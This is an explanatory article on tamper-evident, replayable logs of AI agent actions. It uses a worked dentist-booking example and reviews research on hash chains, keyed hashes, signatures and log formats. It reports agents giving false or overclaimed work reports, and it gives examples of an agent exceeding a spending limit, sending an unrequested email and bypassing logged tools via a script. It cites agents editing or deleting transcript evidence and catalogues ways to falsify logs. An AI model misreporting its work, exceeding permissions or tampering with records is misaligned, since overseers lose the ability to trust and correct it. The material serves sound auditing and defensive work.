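# Tamper-evident, replayable records of what AI agents do for their users, and how to put them into plain language

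## What an agent's action record is and how it can be falsified

An AI agent's action record is a chronological account of what the agent did for its user, such as which accounts it read, what it booked or bought, and what it sent to whom. Computer security used such records long before agents existed. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines an *audit log* as "a chronological record of system activities". It defines an *audit trail* more strictly, as a record sufficient for someone to reconstruct and examine the sequence of events. The stricter definition matters for agents because the user is usually elsewhere while the agent works and has only the record to rely on afterwards.

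### Basic terms

An agent is a language model that acts through tools, together with the software that runs it. The model itself only produces text, so to read a calendar or make a payment it writes a structured request, called a tool call, that names the tool and its arguments. A program outside the model, the harness, processes inputs, carries out tool calls and returns the results (Anthropic, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*). *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) adds that the same code also records what happened during the run. Much of the difficulty with agent records arises because the program that carries out the actions also records them.

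An event is a structured entry in which the harness records what happened, who did it, the arguments used, the result and the time. For a payment, the entry would include the name of the payment tool, the amount, the payee and whether the payment went through. The event log is the ordered sequence of these entries. It is append-only, meaning that the harness adds new entries at the end and does not change old ones.

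Two cryptographic tools come up constantly. A hash function computes a short fingerprint of fixed length, called a hash, from any data. The same data always gives the same hash, changing one digit gives a very different hash, and with a sound hash function, nobody has a practical way to construct other data with the same hash. Someone who notes an entry's hash can therefore check later whether the entry has changed, without keeping a copy of it. In a hash chain, each entry's hash also covers the previous entry's hash. The signer computes a digital signature from the data with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that exactly this data was signed with that private key. The check doesn't show that the data is true, because whoever holds the private key can sign a false record. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026), a design for sealed records of agent runs, concedes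 that no later check would detect this.

### A dentist appointment in eight events

Ana has an agent that can read her calendar, deal with her dental clinic, pay within a spending limit and send email. She gives it a small errand.

| Event | What happens |
|---|---|
| e1 | Ana asks her agent to move her dentist appointment to next week and allows a fee of up to 30 euros. |
| e2 | It reads her calendar (Tuesday 10:00 and Thursday 15:00 are free). |
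| e3 | It queries the clinic (Tuesday costs 45 euros, Thursday 20). |
| e4 | It attempts to pay 45 euros and the spending limit refuses. |
| e5 | It books Thursday. |
| e6 | It pays 20 euros. |
| e7 | It emails Ana's manager that she will be away, which she did not ask for. |
| e8 | It reports "Your appointment is now Thursday at 15:00." |

The agent completes the errand for less than the fee Ana allowed. Its closing message is true but leaves out two events that need explaining. In e4, the agent tried to spend 15 euros more than she had permitted, and only the limit stopped it. In e7, it told her employer something she may have preferred to keep private.

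### Transcripts, closing reports and traces

A run like Ana's leaves several texts behind, and people easily take one for another.

The chat transcript is the conversation as the user sees it, which for Ana is e1 and e8. (Anthropic's engineers use "transcript" for the complete record of a test run, including all tool calls and intermediate results.) *Measuring and Reducing Unusable Replies of LLM Agents* (2026) also starts from the premise that the user has seen only their own messages and the replies sent without tool calls. The more work an agent does through tool calls, the more the transcript leaves out. The paper reports a failure rate of 54% for agents' replies overall and 70% for replies that follow three or more turns of tool calls.

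The closing report, e8, is the agent's own account of its work. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that ends a run by saying "Your flight has been booked", when success depends on whether the database contains a reservation. The gap between such reports and the work has been measured fairly well, at least for programming. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared final messages with logged tool calls in 5,851 coding sessions. A report mentioned about one action in eleven, and a model that read only the report could recover roughly a fifth of the log. Omission on this scale is not a fault in itself, because a summary is supposed to leave things out and these sessions averaged about sixty tool calls.

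Agents also make false statements about their work. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, checked 435 reports against the records of the work and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of them. In one session from the same corpus, an agent said its repair would ensure that certain database tables existed, but its code discarded every command that would have created them. The user found out by restarting the server. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) examined runs in which agents had to go through a set of required files. In 68% of the runs, the agent left at least one file unread. Depending on the model, 59 to 96% of these incomplete runs ended in a misleading report, which either claimed a full review or didn't mention the unread files. In *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a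 study of delegation failures described by users, 10.3% of the users' reports concerned agents that misrepresented what they had done. None of these figures comes from errands like Ana's, where the rates could be higher or lower, but they are reason enough to treat e8 as a claim, because the log can correctly record that the agent sent this sentence even if the sentence is wrong.

A debugging trace comes much closer to an audit record and might well contain all eight events. Developers collect traces to find out why a run went wrong. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) notes that the usual tools are built for internal logs that can be altered and that the same party produces and reads. That is reasonable for a team fixing its own software, but a poor basis for someone else to examine the team's conduct. An administrator can alter or delete a stored trace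 without leaving a sign. Seyedkazemi Ardebili reviewed the documentation of eleven tracing tools in June 2026 and found none that offers cryptographic protection against this. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 90 studies, concludes that even detailed logs do not necessarily provide sufficient evidence.

Unlike a trace, an audit record has to convince people who do not trust its keeper. It also has to include both permissions and actions. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) calls for recording approvals and waivers in the same ledger as technical events. For Ana, the record should therefore include both the 30 euros she allowed in e1 and the 20 euros the agent paid in e6.

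### Who reads the record

Ana wants to know whether the agent did what she asked and whether it did anything else. The second question is harder to answer, because she would not think to ask about an email she doesn't know exists.

The clinic needs the record only if there is a dispute. Suppose Ana later denies that she agreed to Thursday, or to any fee. The clinic then needs to establish whether the agent had her authority when it booked and paid, using a record that Ana's side could not have tailored. Bindschaedler and colleagues treat this kind of dispute, between two organisations over whether an agent's action was authorised, as the case in which a neutral third party must be able to verify the record without trusting either side.

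The agent's operator, the company that runs it for Ana, asks why the agent tried to pay 45 euros after she had set a limit of 30, and whether the same fault could affect other customers. The eight events are not enough to answer these questions. In a scenario from Ojewale and colleagues, a bank's chatbot has steered a customer towards an unsuitable mortgage, and the bank's reviewers need to know which model version, prompt templates and settings were live at the time, and who approved them. Of the log's readers, the operator also has the most to lose from what it contains. Brian Kuan, who wrote a logging package for agents, says in Help Net Security's *Halo-record* that handing a prospective customer your own logs and asking for trust "breaks the oldest rule in assurance".

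An outside auditor asks about many runs at once, such as whether every payment in March stayed within the user's limit. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, break the auditor's task into five questions: what happened, in what context, whether it complied with policy, who was responsible and whether the evidence can be trusted. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, adds that before anyone reads the records, the claim under audit must specify its policy, its scope, the records that would settle it and who writes them. "Our agent is safe" fails this condition because it specifies none of these.

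### Seven ways to falsify the log

| Falsification | Instance in Ana's log | Who could do it |
|---|---|---|
| An entry edited | In e1, 30 euros becomes 50, and the attempt in e4 looks permitted. | Operator, harness; outsider or agent with write access to the stored log |
| An entry deleted | e7 disappears, and with it the email to the manager. | The same |
| Entries reordered | e4 moves behind e6, and a refused first attempt looks like an attempt to charge Ana twice. | The same |
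| Entries cut from the end | e7 and e8 go, and the log stops at the payment. | The same |
| The whole log rewritten | A new e1 to e8, in which Ana asks for the email to her manager, with all hashes recomputed. | Operator, harness; outsider or agent with full control of the log, and of the key if there are signatures |
| An event never written | The harness logs only payments that go through, and e4 leaves no entry. | Harness, operator; agent that acts by a route the harness does not log |
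| An event invented | Between e6 and e7 stands an entry in which Ana approves the email. | Harness, operator; outsider or agent that can add entries |

The operator appears in every row. It owns the storage, configures the harness and in most set-ups would hold any signing key. It can also keep two versions of the record and show one to Ana and the other to the clinic. Bindschaedler and colleagues list this attack as equivocation.

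An outsider has to break in before they can falsify the record. According to Bindschaedler and colleagues, a well-built log can protect the entries written before the break-in, but nothing guarantees the truth of entries written afterward on a machine the attacker controls.

The agent's model does not write the log, and it cannot change the log if its tools have no access to it. But an agent that can run commands on the machine where the harness keeps its log file can edit that file. It may also bypass the log, for instance by writing a small script that sends the email to Ana's manager without the email tool. Zhao describes a constructed case in which a mail gateway shows four emails from an agent's account, but the agent's signed log contains only three. Possible explanations include an email sent outside the logged path, a dropped log entry, and a person using the same account.

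When the harness is the source of a false record, the most likely cause is a design flaw. Dai and colleagues found one in SWE-agent, a widely used harness for coding agents that accepts one tool call per turn. When the model sends several in one reply, the harness rejects the reply, prompts the model for a single call, and saves neither the reply nor the rejection. In one set of 28 runs, 19 of the saved records lacked tool calls that the model had made. Every entry in such a record is true, and the record looks complete. If e4 were left out of Ana's log in the same way, the log would go straight from the price query to the Thursday booking, and the agent would appear to have respected her limit from the start. Nian and colleagues describe a similar case in which an agent drafts an email, a policy check blocks it, the agent changes the content and tries again, and the record keeps only the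 version that was sent. An auditor then cannot tell whether the agent followed the policy from the start or worked around it after being blocked.

Careful reading is an unreliable way to detect altered records. Dai and colleagues altered 115 records in one place each and asked three language models and a human panel which records had been altered. One model flagged 49% of the altered copies and 5% of the untouched ones. Another flagged 85% of the altered copies, but also 42% of the untouched ones. The human panel, judging each record by a majority of three readers, flagged 37% of the altered copies and 10% of the untouched ones.

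### Tamper-evidence, integrity and completeness

A tamper-proof log is one that nobody can change. No file on an operator's disk is tamper-proof, because someone with access can always overwrite or delete it. Cryptography can make a log tamper-evident, which means that changes can be detected but not prevented, much as the seal on a medicine jar shows whether it has been opened but doesn't stop anyone from opening it. Vendors blur the distinction between tamper-proof and tamper-evident. Zhao analyzes the common claim "our logs are complete and tamper-proof" and lists tamper-proofness among the things that no evidence can establish.

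Tamper-evidence also comes in degrees. Nian and colleagues rank records from no protection, through append-only storage and hash chains, to signatures that a third party can verify without relying on the original system. Detecting tampering requires something to compare the record with. In an example from Help Net Security, an operator who keeps the only copy of a hash chain can delete a day of embarrassing entries and recompute the rest, leaving a file that is still consistent.

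All of this concerns integrity, which means that the entries have not changed since the harness wrote them. Completeness means that the log holds every event that should be in it. For example, Ana would read the same seven lines if the operator deleted e7, the entry for the email to her manager, or if the harness never wrote it. Deleting e7 breaks the log's integrity, whereas never writing it leaves integrity intact but makes the log incomplete.

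Zhao proves this by comparing two histories. In the first, the agent never emailed the manager. In the second, it did, but the harness left the event out of the log. The log is identical in both, and every hash and signature verifies. Any rule that reads only this log must therefore return the same verdict for both histories. "No unrequested emails" would be wrong for the second and "violation" would be wrong for the first, so the rule can only return "undecidable". Settling the question requires a record from a second writer outside the harness's control, such as the mail provider. Bindschaedler and colleagues accept this limit and list completeness as a non-goal of their recorder.

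Neither definition covers an invented event. If the harness itself adds an approval that Ana never gave, no entry has changed since the harness wrote it and no real event is missing. The auditing standard ISA 315, from which Zhao borrows the distinction, calls the requirement that recorded events really happened "occurrence" and separates it from completeness. Dai and colleagues added a hash chain to the record kept by aider, a coding harness, then made aider falsify that record as it ran. Aider left out the model's reply in 14 runs and added a sentence the model never produced in another 14, and the chain verified in all 28.

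## Which events are recorded, and by which component

A hash chain covers whatever the harness writes, true or not, so what someone can later prove from a log depends on which details go into each entry and which program writes it. Both choices come before any cryptography.

### One event, field by field

A harness might store e4, the refused payment, like this in JSON, a common text format for structured data:

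```json
{
  "id": "e4",
  "type": "tool_call",
  "actor": "agent:assistant-17",
  "on_behalf_of": "user:ana",
  "permission": {"granted_in": "e1", "max_fee": "30.00 EUR"},
  "arguments": {"tool": "pay", "payee": "dental-clinic", "amount": "45.00 EUR"},
  "result": {"status": "denied", "reason": "spending_limit"},
  "cause": ["e3"],
  "time": "2026-10-07T09:14:22.310Z",
  "versions": {"model": "model-x-2026-09-01", "payment_tool": "2.3.1"}
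}
```

| Field | What nobody can tell from e4 without it |
|---|---|
| `id` | Whether two similar entries are two attempts or one attempt logged twice |
| `type` | Whether this was an attempt to pay, a reply from the payment service or an approval |
| `actor` | Whether the agent, Ana or some other program tried to pay |
| `on_behalf_of` | Whose money was at stake, if the agent serves several people |
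| `permission` | Whether 45 euros was too much, and who set the limit |
| `arguments` | How much the agent tried to pay, and to whom |
| `result` | Whether the money left Ana's account |
| `cause` | What led to the attempt (here, the clinic's prices in e3) |
| `time` | Which prices, limits and settings applied at that moment |
| `versions` | Which software made the mistake, and which other customers were using it |

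The cause pointer is the hardest field to fill in. A pointer to the previous entry records the order of events but not their causes. The agent booked Thursday in e5 because of both the refusal in e4 and the 20-euro price in e3, so the field must be able to hold several identifiers. Nian and colleagues point out that readers have to infer such dependencies from ordinary traces. Even a careful harness must fill in the field partly by guesswork, because it has a record of which results it passed to the model but not of which ones affected the decision.

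The model name a harness requests may not identify the exact model version that answers. *Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026), a proposal from the software company JFrog, therefore provides separate fields for the model requested and the model used.

### Measuring what a log leaves out

Nian and colleagues turn the auditor's five questions into five properties of an agent system. They call them action recoverability (the log shows what happened), lifecycle coverage (it shows the context, including retries and approvals), policy checkability (a program can check rules against it), responsibility attribution (it links each action to whoever was behind it) and evidence integrity. For the first property they define two measures:

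- **Action coverage rate** = relevant actions that appear in the log ÷ relevant actions that took place
- **Record fidelity** = the average, over the actions that appear, of required fields recorded ÷ required fields

Suppose all eight of Ana's events are relevant and each requires the ten fields above. The harness logs only payments that go through, so it omits e4, and it records e6 without the arguments and the result. Coverage is 7/8, or 0.875. Six of the seven recorded events are complete and e6 has eight of its ten fields, so fidelity is (6 + 0.8)/7, or about 0.97. The log shows neither the attempt to pay 45 euros nor how much the agent paid in the end, yet both scores are high. The measures give a calendar query the same weight as a payment. Nian and colleagues leave it to each deployment to decide which scores are good enough, and offer no method for deciding. Nobody can compute the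 coverage rate from the log alone, because its denominator is the number of actions that took place.

Zhao's two histories showed that a missing event can make a rule undecidable. Nian and colleagues prove that a missing field can do the same. Checking a rule such as "no payment exceeds the user's limit" requires certain fields, and if one of them is absent from every entry that bears on the rule, the verdict is "undecidable". This follows from their definition, under which a verdict of "comply" or "violate" requires the relevant entries to contain, between them, every needed field. They concede that the result isn't deep, but it means that if a harness never stores amounts, even a log of a million payments cannot show whether any of them stayed within the limit.

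The converse of this result does not hold. Recording an amount in e6 puts that field in the log but does not help decide e4. The definition is also stricter than common sense. Suppose a rule requires a payment to stay within the limit and Ana to confirm it, but the log has no field for confirmations. A completed payment of 45 euros against a limit of 30 plainly breaks the rule, yet under the definition the case is still "undecidable".

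### Four places to capture events

| Capture point | Sees | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the harness | Prompts, replies, tool calls with arguments and results, and whatever reasoning the model's provider returns | Actions that bypass the harness, and anything its design discards |
| Tool gateway, a program between the agent and its tools | Each call on its route, with arguments, result and any refusal | The conversation with Ana, and calls that take another route |
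| Credential holder, a program that keeps the agent's keys | Each request that needs a key, including those it refuses | Local actions that need no key, and what the service did with the request |
| Operating system | Processes, files and network connections, whatever the harness logs | Which instruction or permission an action belongs to |

If the agent sends e7 from a script, as in the earlier example, the harness may log only that the agent ran a script. A gateway in front of the email tool records nothing, because the script bypasses it. The operating system can record a new process and a connection to a mail server, but it can't show that Ana never asked for the email.

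Most of the logging systems that Wang and colleagues reviewed work inside the harness, where the most context is available. They also describe AgentSight, which attaches probes to the operating system's kernel and to the software that encrypts network traffic. It can observe both an agent's exchanges with its model and its effects on the machine without support from the harness. This approach requires extra work to match each low-level event to something the agent was doing. Few systems combine records from inside the harness with records from the operating system level.

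The credential holder is a promising place to capture e7, because the mail provider will not accept a message from the script without valid credentials. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) proposes a program that keeps the agent's keys in secure hardware, out of the agent's reach. Ana would sign a mandate that lists the permitted services and actions and an expiry date. The program checks each request against the mandate, signs or refuses it, and writes a record at that moment. The record includes which agent acted, under whose mandate, on what target, and whether the program allowed the request. If the mandate included Ana's limit, e4 would be recorded as a refusal. File edits and other local actions need no key, so the program depends on the harness to report them and labels them as harness-reported. The program also emits a signed signal at intervals, so switching it off leaves a visible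 gap.

Ganesan has not built a full version and reports no measurements. The design is also weaker on ordinary computers, because most desktop operating systems cannot prove which process asked for a signature. The record is created at signing, so it shows that the agent had authority to pay 20 euros, but not that the clinic received the money.

### What a real assistant leaves on disk

In *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, Gruber and Hilgert (2026) report a forensic study of OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant and widely used harness. They installed it on a virtual machine, carried out a series of actions, and compared images of the disk from before and after each one.

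OpenClaw's session transcript is a fairly good event log. It pairs each tool call with its result through a shared identifier and keeps the arguments, the output and an error flag. An investigator could reconstruct e4 from it. OpenClaw also writes a separate runtime log, and a tool call that appears there but not in the transcript suggests that someone has altered the transcript. However, OpenClaw deletes runtime logs older than 24 hours, so this check would probably be impossible if Ana complained after three days.

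The operator's question of why the agent tried to pay 45 euros is harder to answer from these files. OpenClaw doesn't store the full context the model received or explicitly log which tools were available. It saves the reasoning the model's provider returns, which for several leading models is only a summary. Gruber and Hilgert tested one version on one operating system, and the software changes quickly, so these details may already be out of date.

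### Cost and current practice

Checking and recording every tool call adds little delay, according to Nian and colleagues' measurements of Aegis, a gateway that some of them built. Aegis intercepts each call, checks it against rules, allows it, blocks it or holds it for a person to decide, and writes a signed, hash-chained record. Over 1,000 consecutive calls, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of delays were no more than 23.1 milliseconds. Ana's errand has six tool calls, so the total delay would be roughly 50 milliseconds, while a single model response takes one to 30 seconds. Aegis also blocked all 48 attacks in a prepared set and wrongly stopped 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. Delay is therefore a poor reason not to record tool calls, although the figures come from a small test by the tool's own makers.

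Nian and colleagues have weaker evidence that current systems fall short. They cite an automated scan of the source code of six open-source agent projects, including OpenHands and SWE-agent, which produced 617 security findings. Of these, 64% concerned tools that accept unchecked input from the model. The scan did not examine the projects' logs. Nian and colleagues argue that a system with such security flaws is unlikely to produce trustworthy records, which is plausible but indirect evidence. The count may also overstate the problem. Only 134 findings fell into the scanner's highest confidence tier, and when a later version of the scanner was run on OpenClaw, it classified 615 of its 680 findings as likely false positives.

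### Intention first, outcome second

If a harness logs a payment only after making it, a crash in between leaves no record of the payment. The harness should therefore log the intended action before it acts and the outcome afterwards. Both entries belong to one event, so the event keeps the number e6. A refusal like e4 needs only one entry, because no payment follows.

*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) builds this order into a proposed logging format submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. The recorder must mark each entry as written before, during or after the action. The first version had no such field, so an operator could comply with a log written afterwards, which is no evidence that any check took place before the action. The current version requires an advance entry whenever the system denies a decision or passes it to a human. For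 systems that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk, it also requires one for every action that moves money, changes something outside the agent or delegates work. An assistant that moves dental appointments probably falls outside that class, so its operator could still log e6 only afterwards.

Whoever writes the entry sets the field, and the value can be wrong. In the draft's own sample log, an entry for a sanctions check is marked as written before the check, but it also gives the check's duration, 145 milliseconds, which nobody could have known in advance. A timestamp from an outside service, which is optional in the draft, would be better evidence of when an entry was written.

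Suppose the machine crashes just after the harness sends the request to pay 20 euros in e6. The log contains an intention without an outcome, and the money may or may not have moved. After restarting, the harness should record that the outcome is unknown and ask the payment service whether the payment went through before trying again, or Ana may pay twice. Sharif's draft requires an error entry that documents the gap when the agent resumes. If the agent never resumes, a monitoring system should close the session with a substitute entry whose outcome is "failure". That describes the session fairly, but a reader could easily conclude that the payment failed. None of the draft's five outcome values (success, failure, timeout, denied and escalated) means "unknown".

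### Refusals, retries, approvals and delegation

An entry for a refusal should give the reason, because an exceeded spending limit and an expired key need different fixes. Sharif's draft lists nine reason codes, including ones for a revoked agent and a sanctions match. None covers an exceeded spending limit, so e4 would need a custom code, which the draft permits.

The record of a retry needs a link to the earlier attempt. If the payment service doesn't answer in e6 and the harness sends the payment again, someone reading a log without that link might not be able to tell whether it was one payment tried twice or two payments. Sharif's format has no dedicated field for this link, although both attempts could cite the same authorisation.

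A missing approval is ambiguous. If Ana's log contains no approval for the email in e7, nobody may have asked her, or the harness may have failed to record her answer. Nian and colleagues suggest explicit markers for the start and end of each phase, but regard the problem as open. An approval should cover one specific action. In Ganesan's design, Ana's phone would show her the exact payment, and she would approve it by signing a hash of it. A signature for a payment of 45 euros would not be valid for a payment of 50, and the harness could not forge an approval because it doesn't have her key. Ganesan acknowledges the risk that she might still approve without reading.

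Delegation can obscure who gave an instruction. Suppose Ana's agent passes the booking to a second agent. To attribute the booking, a reader must follow the chain from the booking tool through both agents to Ana. Aegis records the program that made the call and its session, but not the full chain. In OpenClaw, a task that the main agent gives to a subagent appears in the subagent's transcript as a message from the "user". Anyone who opened only that file could mistake the agent's instruction for Ana's. OpenClaw also keeps a list that connects subagents to their tasks, but by default it may remove an entry an hour after creating it.

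### When the logs are gone

Nian and colleagues also tested what an auditor can recover without logs. Their method, implicit execution tracing, uses secret keys to slightly bias each agent's choice of words. An auditor with the keys can later estimate which agent wrote which passage of a joint text. In groups of four to six agents, the method attributed 82 to 87% of tokens (words or parts of words) correctly. In a separate stress test that removed all agent identifiers, agent-level accuracy was only 21.5 to 24.5%, compared with at most 4.2% for other methods.

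This would be little help to Ana, because a single agent wrote all her messages and the method does not cover a payment that left no text behind. It also works only if someone built it in before the run. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot check rules or repair an altered log.

### Competing formats

No common format has settled these questions. Sharif's proposal is the most detailed, with twelve mandatory fields and seven types of action. It is an individual Internet-Draft intended to become a standard, but it has no such status yet. The current version, its second, is dated 19 August 2026 and expires on 19 February 2027 unless a new version replaces it.

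The draft fits Ana's errand poorly in some respects. Its action types describe only what an agent does, so e1, a user's instruction, has no obvious place. It has no field for the person the agent acts for. Its parent field must point to the entry just before, so the field cannot serve as a cause pointer. To protect privacy, the draft stores tool arguments only as hashes. An auditor who reads e4 would see that the system denied a payment, but not that the amount was 45 euros, unless the recorder also filled in an optional cost field or kept the arguments in a separate store. By the reasoning of Nian and colleagues, the log alone might then not be enough to decide whether the agent followed a rule about spending limits.

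When an agent has a cryptographic identity signed by an outside authority, Sharif also wants a component independent of the agent to write the log. He argues that such a component has no incentive to omit anything. This is true as far as the agent is concerned, but the operator may well run the gateway too, and the operator does have an incentive to omit events. An appendix partly addresses this by recommending that someone other than the operator keep the append-only copy.

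Kainan and Hershman, by contrast, want the session log to be as complete as possible, including prompts, reasoning, arguments and results. They would then use a hash to bind the log to a signed statement about the outcome, such as a code change. The statement must name an accountable owner, which in their customer support example is the support team, not the customer. They describe the components but do not report a system in operation.

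OpenTelemetry, an open standard for tracing software of all kinds, organises a run as nested spans. Each span covers one operation, such as a model call, and points to the operation that started it. OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI provide common names for the details of these operations. Spans can represent parallel work directly, whereas Sharif forbids branches within a session and gives each parallel path its own session. Nesting shows that a payment was part of the errand, but not what permission the agent had to make it.

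Wang and colleagues warn that records with the same structure can differ in meaning, so converting all these records to one layout would not be enough either. In Sharif's format, "success" in an entry written before an action means the agent may proceed, while in an entry written afterwards it means the action worked. A program that counted successful payment entries could therefore count Ana's single payment to the clinic twice.

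## Making later changes to the record detectable

Whatever format the harness uses, someone could still alter the log file later. *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991) approaches this problem by comparison with a laboratory notebook. The notebook has numbered, sewn-in pages and no gaps between entries, and a notary stamps it from time to time, so a scientist who wanted to backdate an idea would have to tamper with the binding. In the paper's digital version, a client sends the hash of a document to a time-stamping service, and each certificate the service issues contains data from the one before. To insert a document later, the service would have to alter certificates that other clients already hold.

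The company Surety has used this scheme since 1995, according to Decentralized Thoughts' *The First Blockchain or How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (2020), and in 2018 it was still printing its latest hash in the *New York Times*. Today's tamper-evident agent logs also link their entries and place a hash where the log's keeper cannot retract it. Designs in between added keys, signatures and hash trees, each to counter attacks that a plain chain leaves open.

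### A hash chain over Ana's log

For each event in Ana's log, the harness computes the chained hash as follows:

h_i = H(h_{i−1} || canon(e_i))

H is a hash function such as SHA-256, || joins two pieces of data end to end, and canon(e_i) is event e_i written out according to fixed rules. The chain starts from an agreed value h_0, such as a row of zeros. The harness stores each hash next to its event, and the last hash, h_8, is the chain head.

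Suppose someone changes the amount in e4 from 45 euros to 25. The refusal then looks like a fault in the spending limit rather than an attempt by the agent to exceed it. Anyone who recomputes h_4 from h_3 and the edited event gets a different value from the stored one. The editor can replace the stored h_4, but then h_5 no longer matches, because the harness computed it from the old h_4. To hide the edit, the editor has to replace all five hashes from h_4 to h_8. This is easy, because the formula is public and requires no secret, and a laptop computes five hashes in far less than a millisecond.

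Deleting e7, the email to Ana's manager, works the same way. The editor removes the entry, renumbers e8 and computes its hash as H(h_6 || canon(e8)). The log now has seven events, all with correct hashes, and a reader who has only this file cannot tell it from an unaltered one.

Removing e8 is easier still, because the hashes h_1 to h_7 stay the same. Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson (2026), whose *BioFirewall* system screens AI agents' plans for editing genomes, point out that every beginning of a valid chain is itself a valid chain, so a log with its last entries removed looks like a complete one. They say their own hash-chained log reveals accidental damage and tampering by people without special access, but not a rewrite by someone who controls both the log and the program that checks it.

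A reader who noted the number 8 and the hash h_8 beforehand would notice all three changes. A hash chain is useful mainly because someone has to guard only one number and one 32-byte hash, rather than a log of any length.

### Canonical encoding and false alarms

A hash function works on bytes, and the same event can be encoded as many different byte sequences. In JSON, field order has no meaning, extra spaces are allowed, and 45.0 and 45.00 are the same number. If the harness hashes e4 with `type` before `actor` and a database later returns the fields in alphabetical order, the check fails even though nobody has changed anything. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) therefore treats the choice of encoding as a security matter, because two systems may hash different bytes while treating them as the same event.

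A canonical encoding allows exactly one way to write each event. The standard for JSON, RFC 8785, sorts the field names, fixes the form of numbers, removes spaces and requires UTF-8 character encoding. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (Fernandez, 2026) uses it for signed records of human decisions about halted agents. Bindschaedler and colleagues chose deterministic CBOR, a binary format with fixed rules, for their Agent Flight Recorder, partly because numbers and accented letters cause trouble in JSON. In Ana's log, the harness avoids the trouble with numbers by writing the amount as text ("45.00 EUR"). A clinic name like "Café Dental" could still cause trouble, because Unicode has two ways to write "é".

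Changes to the log's schema, the list of fields in each event, are another cause of false alarms. Suppose the operator adds a currency field in November, and the checking program then includes it in every hash. All of October's events now fail the check. According to the PyPI page for *waxseal*, a Python library for agent logs, this happened to an unnamed production system, and its entire history suddenly appeared to be forged. Waxseal avoids the problem by chaining only a fixed header of six fields. One of these is a hash of the event's content, so the content can take any form. Another identifies the header's schema. If the checking program doesn't recognise that schema, it reports the entry as "unverifiable" rather than as tampered with.

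Separating "unverifiable" from "tampered" is sensible, because people switch off alarms that are usually false. But judging by the order of checks on the PyPI page, a forger could edit entry e4, mark it with an unknown schema, leave the stored hash unchanged and get "unverifiable" when the correct result is "tampered". An auditor should ask the operator to explain every entry marked "unverifiable".

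### Keyed hashes and erased keys

The edit to e4 went undetected because anyone can compute a plain hash. A keyed hash, or message authentication code (MAC), also requires a secret key. If the harness adds a seal s_i = MAC(K, h_i) to each entry, someone who can write to the log file but cannot read the key K cannot produce valid seals for a changed e4 or for a log without e7. That person can still cut e8 off the end undetected, because the seals on the first seven entries remain valid.

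However, the harness needs the key to write, so the key is usually on the same machine as the log. An intruder who takes over the machine gets both and can write and seal a completely new log. The intruder could be the agent itself. Brömme cites an investigation by the research organisations METR and Redwood Research into the attack that OpenAI's agents carried out on the company Hugging Face in July 2026. The investigators documented attempts by agents to spoof, edit or delete evidence in transcripts.

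Schneier and Kelsey (1999), in *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*, describe a cheap method of protecting the entries that a machine wrote before an intruder captured it. The intruder can neither read them nor change or destroy them unnoticed. The protection against changes depends on replacing the key after every entry:

K_{i+1} = H(K_i), after which the machine erases K_i

Before Ana's errand begins, the harness creates K_1 and gives a copy to an auditor. It seals e1 with K_1, hashes K_1 to get K_2, and erases K_1, then does the same for each later event. After e8, the machine holds only K_9. An intruder who breaks in that evening would need K_4 to change e4 and reseal it, but nobody knows a practical way to reverse the hash function and recover K_4 from K_9. The auditor can compute the later keys from K_1 and check all eight seals.

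The changing keys also help detect entries removed from the end of the record. If the intruder removes e8, seven seals remain, and a machine that has sealed seven entries should hold K_8. This machine holds K_9, and the intruder cannot turn K_9 back into K_8. According to its PyPI page, waxseal detects truncation this way.

An intruder can still use the current key to seal false entries after the break-in, which no logging scheme prevents. The scheme also fails if the intruder finds a surviving copy of an old key. Waxseal's author concedes that Python cannot reliably wipe a key from memory, and a nightly backup of the machine might also contain one.

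The operator can carry out the other attack. If its software created K_1, it can keep a copy and reseal an altered log months later. Even if the operator is honest, anyone who can check a seal can also forge one, because both require the same key. If Ana's operator and the clinic both held K_1 and produced different logs, a court could not tell which had changed its log. For this reason, Yavuz, Ning and Reiter object that such schemes are unsuitable for records the public must be able to audit, such as financial records.

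### What signatures add for outsiders

If the operator digitally signs each chain head together with the number of entries, Ana, the clinic or a judge can verify the signature without being able to forge one. The operator also cannot later deny having signed h_8 unless it claims that someone stole its key. Fernandez excludes stolen keys from his system's guarantees, but for important decisions he suggests requiring signatures from several people with separate keys.

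An intruder who finds the signing key on the machine can sign a forged log. Ali and colleagues say their published release keeps its key inside the screening program, which is good enough only for development. For real use, they call for keeping the key in separate hardware or a managed store, and for verification by someone who cannot sign. Schneier and Kelsey's method of erasing keys also works for signatures, an extension Kelsey credits to Jason Holt in an email that Travis H. quotes in *Interesting bit of a quote* (2006).

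Signatures take more computation than hashes. The prototype in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) logged 1,750 events per second on one processor core, and 10,500 when another machine did the signing. Ana's agent produces eight events per errand, so the extra computation matters only to operators with very many customers.

The operator can still delete e7, recompute the chain and sign the new head. But if Ana's phone received the first signed head, "8 entries, h_8", at the end of the errand, she can show anyone two statements signed by the operator that cannot both be true of the same log. Without a signature, she would have only a number that she might have made up. A signature is therefore most useful when someone outside the operator keeps it, because otherwise a dishonest operator can sign as many histories as it likes.

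### Merkle trees and short proofs

If the clinic kept the signed head h_8 and now wants to prove that the agent's payment in e6 was in the log, it has to recompute h_7 and h_8. With the chain defined above, this requires the full text of e7 and e8, so the operator would have to show the clinic an email to Ana's manager to prove a payment of 20 euros. In a long log, the clinic might need millions of later entries.

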